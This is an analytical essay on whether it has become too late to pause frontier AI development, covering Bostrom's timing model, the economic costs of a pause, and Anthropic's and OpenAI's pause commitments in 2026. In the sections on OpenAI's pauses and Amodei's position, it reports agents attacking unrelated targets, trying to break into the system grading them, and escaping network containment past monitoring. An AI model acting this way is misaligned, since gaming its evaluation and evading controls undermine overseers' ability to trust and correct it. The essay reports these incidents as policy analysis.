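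The last item on Bostrom's list is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each time the restart date came, they might prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors might do the same. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* had already argued in 2023 that a pause had a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban, whatever its supporters intended. Escalation of commitment could make this more likely, since officials who had imposed a costly pause would find it awkward to admit that it was no longer useful.

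Past restrictions give some support to the fear that a pause would become permanent. Critics of a pause point out that societies which block a new technology often do so indefinitely, and several countries have gone decades without building nuclear power plants. But other countries kept building them, and power companies could burn coal or gas instead. AI could bring much greater benefits and has fewer substitutes, which supports Katja Grace's view that a permanent halt is unlikely. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one dominant actor or an international body had broad control over the timing.

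An international agreement could reduce the risk by expiring on a fixed date unless its members voted to renew it. The expiry date would also reassure people who fear cheating during a very long pause, though it would worry people who think a restart should depend on evidence that the next models are safe.

Nearly all the dangers on Bostrom's list existed in 2023, so although they may be good reasons to oppose a pause, they do not show that it has become too late for one. The main exception is the difficulty of enforcing a pause, which grows as powerful chips spread and is therefore a reason to act sooner.

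### Pausing now or at human level

Some people who favour a pause want to delay it until AI reaches human level. They think models will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and human-level AI will help with safety research. Bostrom advises developers to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before releasing it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up the first stage and spend the time saved on safety once they have AGI.

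His conclusion depends on whose interests he counts. The paper considers only people alive today, most of whom will die of disease or old age without a medical revolution. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would raise the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it at once is better for these people than never doing so when

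(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. This compares a launch with never building superintelligence, and a pause offers a later launch at a lower risk. In the simplest version of his model with delay, suppose that safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the best delay is zero. It is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, then, people who think AI is very dangerous should want a long pause.

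In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent. Bostrom cautioned when he posted the paper online that it leaves out other important considerations, including an analysis that prioritises reducing existential risk. Such an analysis would probably favour a longer delay. The paper cites his earlier finding that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

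The writer Michael Dickens disagrees with the plan to wait for a different reason. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that stopping would be harder once AI can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, which is how he defines human level. Such a system would be enormously valuable, so companies would lobby hard against a pause. If it could speed up safety research, it could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because AI tends to do best at tasks with easily measured results. Someone in a garage might be able to do work that once took a team of PhDs, which would make secret projects harder to catch.

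Dickens also distrusts the judgement of developers who plan to use up their lead at the last minute. They would have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain catastrophe, while under great pressure to believe that continuing was safe. Experiments on escalation of commitment lend this some support, particularly the finding by Schultze and colleagues that people responsible for a failing decision are biased towards it when they evaluate evidence.

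Waiting also works only if someone can recognise the right moment and stop in time. Governments would have to decide to act, agree terms with their rivals and bring in other countries, which could take years. In Gan's scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, and developers working at full speed get through that half in about three months. A government that waited for the halfway point would already have accepted a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe, and would then have about three months to arrange a pause. The scenario is deliberately alarming, but any plan to stop late faces a similar problem if progress accelerates.

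Bostrom's argument concerns how much a pause would achieve now or later, and Dickens's concerns how likely each pause is to happen, so both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year pause now would cut the remaining risk by 30 per cent, while one when AI reaches human level would cut it by 60 per cent. If only one of them can happen, waiting is better only if the later pause is more than half as likely to happen as the earlier one. The danger in the meantime raises that threshold.

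An early pause could also make a later one more likely. Governments would have practised monitoring data centres, negotiators would know their counterparts, and the public would have seen that stopping is possible. But people might resent a pause that seemed unnecessary, as many came to resent COVID-19 restrictions. A pause in training would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, so the resentment would probably be milder.

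Dickens acknowledges that public opposition might make stopping easier later. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts to take their jobs, their anger might outweigh the economic pressure to continue. He hopes this will happen, but doesn't think the possibility justifies waiting. A movement driven by unemployment might also demand protection for workers and care little about what companies train.

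The AI Futures Project's plan combines early preparation with a late pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Reaching an agreement six years before the pause answers part of Dickens's objection, but both countries would have to keep AI development to a slow schedule during those six years. Lifland's more recent proposal starts with an American pause instead.

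The choice between the two dates may matter less than it seems. Dickens notes that by the time governments have the political support and rules they need for a pause, AI may already have reached human level.

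## The argument that too much now depends on AI

A pause could cause a recession even if every developer joined it and it ended without a sudden jump in capability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, has made this argument most clearly. In November 2025 he warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2026 he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", as Bove reported in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026).

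Sacks began that sentence with "At this point", which makes it sound like a "too late" argument. Premise 2, that something has changed, is true, because AI spending was much smaller when the first call for a pause appeared in 2023. But Sacks also opposed slowing AI down while he was in office, so he may never have accepted premise 1, that stopping was once acceptable.

### Past spending, future spending and models in use

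People who say that too much depends on AI may mean the money companies have already spent, the income people would lose if companies stopped building and training, or the services people would lose if someone switched off existing models. The money already spent is a sunk cost, so it is no reason to continue.

The largest figures in the debate mostly describe future spending. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and reports critics' view that such sums will always outweigh safety. Companies have already promised some of this money. Anthropic owes billions for computing power although its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). But a pause could still prevent much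 of the spending. This would harm builders and chipmakers, who would lose income, but the $7 trillion would not be wasted, because companies have not yet spent it.

Switching off models in use would do the most immediate damage, since OpenAI alone has around a billion users, but most proposals for a pause would leave those models running. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement would let people keep using existing ones. A clinic that uses AI to write up appointments could keep doing so when a pause began.

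An interviewer recently suggested to the US senator Bernie Sanders that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. In Tangermann's *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (2026), Sanders replies that the companies should have thought about that before investing so much in a technology that their own leaders call dangerous. That may be fair to the companies, but many of the people who would lose their jobs in a recession had no say in those investments. The interviewer's forecast also does not apply directly to a halt to training, which would allow data centre construction to continue.

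### How much growth comes from AI

The large cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The research group Epoch AI put total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares this with about 3 per cent of US GDP, although companies spend some of the money abroad.

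Sacks said that AI accounted for 75 per cent of US growth in the first quarter of 2026. As Bove explains, investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 of the 2 percentage points of growth. These categories include much spending unrelated to AI, such as drug research.

The figure also does not account for imports. If an American company buys $10 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and GDP does not change because it excludes imports. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that imports largely cancelled out the surge in investment. They still did after the government revised its third-quarter figures, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

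Estimates of AI's contribution therefore vary widely. The table includes one for 2025 from Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Source | Period | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | 75% of growth, before subtracting imports |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero, after subtracting imports |

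Even an accurate figure for AI's contribution would not show what would happen without it, because some of the workers and materials it uses would be employed elsewhere, as Yglesias argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). There are signs that AI is taking resources from other industries. The economist Dean Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to his *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026).

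Housing investment fell at a 3.3 per cent rate in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes it to high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, some builders could move from data centres to houses, though this would take time.

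### What a halt to frontier training would remove

We can use computing power to estimate roughly how much spending depends on frontier training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was about 38 per cent of the worldwide total, which Epoch AI estimates at about 16 million. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users that year. If the others did the same, frontier research and training took about 19 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

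The final training runs that produce new models use much less computing power. Epoch AI found that they accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on computing power in 2024, and that most of the rest went on experiments. At that rate, a pause that stopped only the final runs would affect less than 2 per cent of AI computing power.

The shares have probably risen since 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry. The high estimate below therefore assumes that the five developers have half of the world's computing power and use 66 per cent of that half to improve their models. The 66 per cent figure comes from an illustrative example in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), not from a measurement.

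| What stops | Share of AI computing power | Spending per year | Share of US GDP | If half goes on imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.8% | $18 billion | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| All frontier research and training | 19% | $190 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The same, high estimate | 33% | $330 billion | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that companies divide their new spending the same way as their existing computing power. They also treat all the spending as American and assume nobody else would want the chips, which makes the loss look larger than it would be. Demand for AI services appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so companies could probably sell most of what they stopped using for research. Dean and Larsen propose something similar as a form of pacing. In their example, the share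 of computing power that improves models falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while customers receive 51 per cent. But chips bought to serve customers would still add to the overhang.

The estimates could also be too low. Many investors are paying for data centres because they expect much better models, and if a pause ended that hope, spending could fall by far more than the share that training uses. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a wider retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth and probably would not cause a recession if demand for AI services held up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would suffer more, and a government weighing a worldwide pause would have to count their losses too.

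Most of the jobs at risk are in construction. The American Edge Project, a group that campaigns for the technology industry, expects data centres to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones. The temporary jobs would end anyway once the buildings were complete, so a pause would bring some of those losses forward.

### Share prices and recession

A pause could do more damage through the stock market. People spend more when their shares rise, and Chinn cites an estimate that this effect explained about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute calculates that a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP, assuming people spend 2 cents less for each dollar they lose. Chinn uses 2.7 cents, which would make the reduction $270 billion, or nearly 0.9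 per cent of GDP.

Adding the high estimate for training gives a loss of about 1.4 per cent of GDP. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, on the government's first estimate. The loss would slow growth seriously, but growth would probably stay positive. Chinn warns, however, that a disorderly fall in the markets would create uncertainty, which would reduce spending further. An economy that was already weak could well go into recession.

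The boom may also end without a pause. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028. If so, some of the harm that people attribute to a pause would happen anyway, and a pause in 2029 might cost the economy less than one in 2026. Sacks's argument would then weaken with time.

Premise 3 also requires comparing the harm of a pause with the harm of going on. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the lives of the country's 340 million people at about $4,400 trillion. Suppose a pause caused a recession that cost 5 per cent of a year's GDP, or about $1.5 trillion. On these figures, the pause would be worth the cost if it reduced the chance of everyone in the country dying by more than about 1 in 3,000. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the medical advances a pause would delay and the harms of unemployment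 that GDP does not measure. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can hardly reject a pause because of a recession, unless they think the pause would barely reduce the risk.

### How America stopped making weapons

The United States has shut down a much larger part of its economy than AI before. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that a sudden end to the Second World War would bring the worst unemployment any economy had faced. Military spending then fell from more than a third of GDP in 1945 to about a twentieth in 1947.

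GDP dropped by nearly 12 per cent in 1946, almost as much as in the worst year of the Depression. But unemployment stayed near 4 per cent and households consumed more than before, because factories went back to making cars and refrigerators. Most of the lost output was weapons that nobody needed any more. The unemployment rate understated the harm, though, since it did not count the many women who left factory jobs and stopped looking for work.

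The country was unusually well placed to recover, because families had saved a great deal during the war and wanted things they had been unable to buy. AI spending is less than a tenth as large relative to the economy, so replacing it should be easier. The war economy is a poor guide to the effect of a fall in share prices, though, because it had not made households rich on paper. The housing crash of 2008 is a closer comparison in that respect, but Bivens notes that people cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar they lose in housing wealth as for each dollar they lose in shares. He also doubts that the AI boom relies on such fragile borrowing.

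### Trillions of dollars against a pause

Some people think the money invested in AI makes a pause politically impossible. In John Collison's August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said a pause was "just not possible". One of his reasons was that proposing even slight restrictions had left him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

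This is evidence of lock-in by interests. Investors who expect to lose money from a pause will resist it whether it would make the world safer or more dangerous, so their resistance is not evidence of either. If a government compensated them in full, they might stop objecting, but the pause would affect safety in the same way. In the same interview Amodei said he would give up some economic growth, accepting 9 per cent instead of 10, to insure against the dangers of AI.

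Investors also stand to lose less if all developers pause than if only one does. In late 2025 Anthropic projected a loss of about $5.2 billion for the year, including $4.1 billion for research computing, according to Epoch AI. Without that spending, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion. A company that stopped alone could lose customers to a rival with a better model, but if every developer stopped, no rival would have one. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would still lose money, though some might prefer a profitable company to one that keeps spending to compete.

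The money at stake has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This growth makes organised opposition to a pause stronger than it was in 2023. But voters can oppose investors, and Tangermann reports that supporters of both parties united against data centres in the 2026 midterm elections.

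### When governments cannot do without AI

This argument is most likely to become true where governments and armed forces rely on AI. Investors can move their money elsewhere and builders can find other work, but a government whose staff have forgotten how to do a job may need years to retrain them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency once employed 1,000 people who each decided 10 benefit claims a day. With AI, it needs only 200 people to decide the same 10,000 claims. If the agency lost the AI, those 200 could decide 2,000 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 8,000 each working day. If hiring and training replacements took six months, about a million people would be waiting by the end of that time. If the agency had kept 600 staff, the backlog would be half as large.

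During a pause in training, a benefits agency that relies on AI would keep its existing model, so there would be no backlog. The pause would harm the agency only if it needed a better model, for example because fraudsters had learned to fool the old one. Reliance on AI therefore makes it much harder to withdraw a model than to pause training. This is still a serious problem, since a government might discover that the model running its benefits system was unsafe and be unable to switch it off.

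Agencies could measure their reliance by switching off their AI systems for a day and recording how much of the usual work their staff completed. They could also estimate how long it would take to train enough people to do the rest, and check whether another company's model could take over. Repeating the test each year would show whether withdrawal was becoming harder.

Armed forces need a different test, because an old model may be useless against an enemy with a new one. In an exercise, one side could use the latest model and the other a year-old model. If the side with the older model usually lost, a year's pause by one country alone would endanger its defence. Commanders could then repeat the exercise with the older model on both sides, to see how their forces would fare if both countries had paused.

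## What AI companies have said and done about stopping

A company can stop training its own models whether or not anyone else does. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, for days or weeks at a time. Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would stop if its safety measures fell behind its models, but withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the Future of Life Institute's letter, described three possibilities. Existing methods might be nearly enough to make advanced AI safe, safety might be difficult but achievable, or it might be impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. If safety was close to impossible, Anthropic thought the right response might be to concentrate on safety research, "halting AI progress in the meantime". Because signs of such a situation might be sudden and hard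 to spot, Anthropic wanted to act as though it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

In the same document, Anthropic explained why it builds frontier models despite these fears. It expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in models close to human level, so researchers without such models could not study those problems.

That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards once a model crossed one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks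 within a few months.

Anthropic promised to stop alone if a condition was met, which is different from calling for a halt in 2023. But it once considered stopping alone acceptable, so it has a better claim to premise 1 of the "too late" argument than most people who oppose a pause.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The third version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise, mainly because of competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

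In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

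Only part of this describes a change since 2023. Competition had grown, and the thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. But governments had not done what Anthropic hoped they would, and Anthropic had recognised from the beginning that it would probably need their help with the strongest safeguards. A company that paused in 2024 would also have had less careful rivals. The February argument is therefore partly a "too late" argument and partly an admission that the original promise depended on government help that Anthropic did not get.

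The new policy still contains two promises to delay development. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. That is the situation Anthropic says it fears, and the one in which a company that paused alone would lose the most ground.

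Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Other companies' actions later that year make this claim look too strong, at least for short pauses. Anthropic itself soon said that a single laboratory could pause immediately.

### The offer to pause together

That description comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 text that revived the public argument about a pause. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. A pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, because it would change which company led without giving the world time to deliberate.

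The text mentions arms control as a precedent, but warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier verification systems took decades to build. Its position is close to premise 4, since the form of stopping Anthropic prefers is not yet available. But Anthropic treats this as a problem to work on, and promised research into the systems a joint pause would need.

The evidence for urgency came from inside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to what Anthropic was doing with this advantage. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he proposed that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research,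 while everyone else could, so that the frontier would stop advancing and the leader would not gain power over the rest. Howard does not want to slow AI's self-improvement, but he thought anyone who did should take this approach.

OpenAI took a different view in a report published the day before Anthropic's text. It wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within weeks, however, OpenAI was pausing its own training.

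### OpenAI's pauses

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported at the time that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause itself to July.

The second began with a containment failure on 20 September, when an AI agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)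 quotes the company as saying that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls.

OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and running more tests in which people try to break the system. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full halt lasted less than 11 days because OpenAI had at first stopped only one run. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

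The two pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice without an agreement with its rivals. They are much weaker evidence that a company could halt for six months, since few competitors could overtake OpenAI in 11 days. OpenAI also had a specific fault to repair, whereas a company that stopped because it did not know how to align its next model could not predict when it would be ready to resume. But OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again, as it had in September.

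### Amodei's position

Amodei published his first pacing essay eight days before OpenAI's agent escaped. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, but he had since become persuaded that AI companies must slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system grading it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

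He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

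He thinks researchers can learn far more in an extra month now than they could in 2023, which counts against a "too late" argument. If he is right, *D* (the harm of stopping minus the harm of continuing) should have fallen, unless some other danger of stopping, such as the arrival of Chinese competitors, has grown by more.

Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause apply to some kinds of pause better than others. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first does not apply to a verified pause by all developers. The benefits of AI are a reason against any delay, but a one-year pause would postpone them no longer than pacing that delayed progress by a year. His belief that developers can build AI safely is a reason not to give up AI altogether, but not a reason to refuse a temporary halt that would help them build it safely. His strongest argument against a temporary joint pause is that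 it is infeasible, and Anthropic, in its June text, treats that as something people might change.

That text also seems to conflict with the word "undesirable", since Anthropic considered it good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two would be consistent if Amodei wants the option to exist but doesn't want anyone to use it yet. If so, he has not said what would make him want to use it, other than concluding that safe AI is impossible.

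### The voluntary steps

Amodei's November essay announced two measures, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarised the same day. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and a very mild version of what Howard proposed in June. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

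Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much the waiting period would delay two milestones if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of its own development. The table shows the median estimates for this period and for the longer wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
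|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay adds only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and the delayed run starts from a better position. The 14-day waiting period adds more because it applies to every new AI model, and each wait holds back the research that would produce the next one. By the second milestone, it has added about 28 days.

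Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but four weeks is about 8 per cent of a year. Even the 60- to 90-day rule would provide less than half a year, although he would let a government agency extend it substantially. Lifland welcomes the 14-day rule partly as practice, which is sensible.

The delay was short given the speed of Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, which it did not, working at that speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced as much progress as about 92 weeks at its earlier speed.

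Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, the first stage of training, a very substantial delay for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers disagreed about whether the pause would really slow Anthropic down. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would spend the time and computing power on later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a fake delay would be foolish because somebody inside the company would expose it. Outsiders could settle this if Anthropic published the training schedule it had before the announcement.

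### Whether this is escalation of commitment

Under Feldman and Wong's definition, a company can escalate a commitment only if it has sunk costs, has received bad news and can choose to withdraw. AI companies have sunk costs. They can also choose whether to continue their own training, as OpenAI demonstrated, although none of them can decide on a worldwide pause.

In the classic cases of escalation of commitment, the project was losing money or falling behind schedule. Negative feedback is harder to identify at Anthropic, which has had very little of it as a business. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

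Anthropic also says that it exists to make AI safer, and its February announcement reported setbacks toward that goal. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help to create a consensus about AI's risks, but they mostly had not. It had also hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clear, but they had moved slowly. It then kept developing frontier models and gave up its promise to pause. Continuing with a strategy after reporting that parts of it have failed is the closest match to escalation of commitment in the record. Anthropic could answer that other parts had worked, since competitors adopted similar policies and several governments made such frameworks compulsory.

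The safety incidents fit the definition less clearly, because feedback is negative only when results are worse than expected. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that AI systems might deceive people and pursue dangerous goals. If its plans already allowed for such incidents, they were no reason to change those plans. But Amodei wrote that the events of the summer convinced him that more caution was necessary, so by his own account they were worse than he had expected.

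The September escape was clear bad news for OpenAI. An assumption in its safety case had failed, and the company withdrew for a time. That is the opposite of escalation, though it was a small withdrawal from a very large commitment.

Even if the companies meet the definition, they may be right to continue. Four features of their conduct could point to bias.

### Responsibility and public commitment

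The people who would have to stop developing AI are largely the people who started the work. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and still runs it, and several of its founders had earlier helped to discover how reliably AI improves with more computing power. If responsibility biases how people evaluate evidence, as Schultze and colleagues found, we would expect it to affect these founders. But experiments on responsibility have had mixed results, and some people with no stake in AI companies oppose a pause just as firmly. Amodei has also moved towards supporting a slowdown as the evidence of danger has grown, whereas a strongly biased founder would be more likely to explain that evidence away.

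Public commitments usually make it embarrassing to withdraw from a project, but Anthropic had publicly promised to stop as well as to build. According to Semafor, a board member described the old pause rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Such a rule is useful only if the people who can undo it refuse to. Anthropic's board could change the policy, and did so before the company had ever had to pause under it.

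The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Anthropic has always called the policy a living document that it would revise as it learned more. But a promise to stop matters most once a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to revise the promise.

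### Changed criteria

Organisations that escalate their commitment to a project often change the standard by which they judge it. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its scaling policy, so readers can check whether it has done this.

| Date | Loosened or removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model; now six | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
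| March 2025 | Promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for AI that could help state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at the third safety level | |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause alone | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

The May 2025 change looks the most suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied the third level's safeguards. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had reached that view a year earlier.

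Some of the changes in the log made Anthropic's policy stricter, with tighter rules and thresholds for abilities it had not originally considered. But the central rule, on when to stop, used to depend on Anthropic's own safeguards and now also depends on its competitors. Under the new rule, Anthropic could continue because a rival was close behind, even if its models were just as dangerous as those the old rule was meant for.

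The burden of proof may also have shifted. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence otherwise, which made doubt a reason for caution. In 2026 Amodei said the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so doubt alone would not be enough. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 document never said that Anthropic would halt just for being unsure.

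The training delay is evidence against escalation of commitment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and postponed the run because it fell short. A company that was escalating its commitment would be expected to lower its standard to keep to its schedule. However, Anthropic has not shown outsiders what the new standard is.

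### Incentives and the critics

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. He wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf notes that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors adopt tests that it already carries out. He also doubts that evaluators working inside the company would stay independent, because they would see colleagues earning several times as much and might eventually apply for the same jobs. Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have the force of law behind them.

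The November essay partly addresses this. In it, Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and letting the government block both the release of dangerous models and their use inside the companies that built them. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. These rules would also bind Anthropic, and they could be good policy even though they might suit it better than its rivals.

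On 18 November, the day before the share offering, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause. They had collected more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people who wanted AI to speed up and others who wanted it to stop.

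Amodei defends his company by arguing that it can do more good by taking part. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company that also succeeds commercially leads competitors to copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and says those companies nearly always take more interest in it afterwards. He admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

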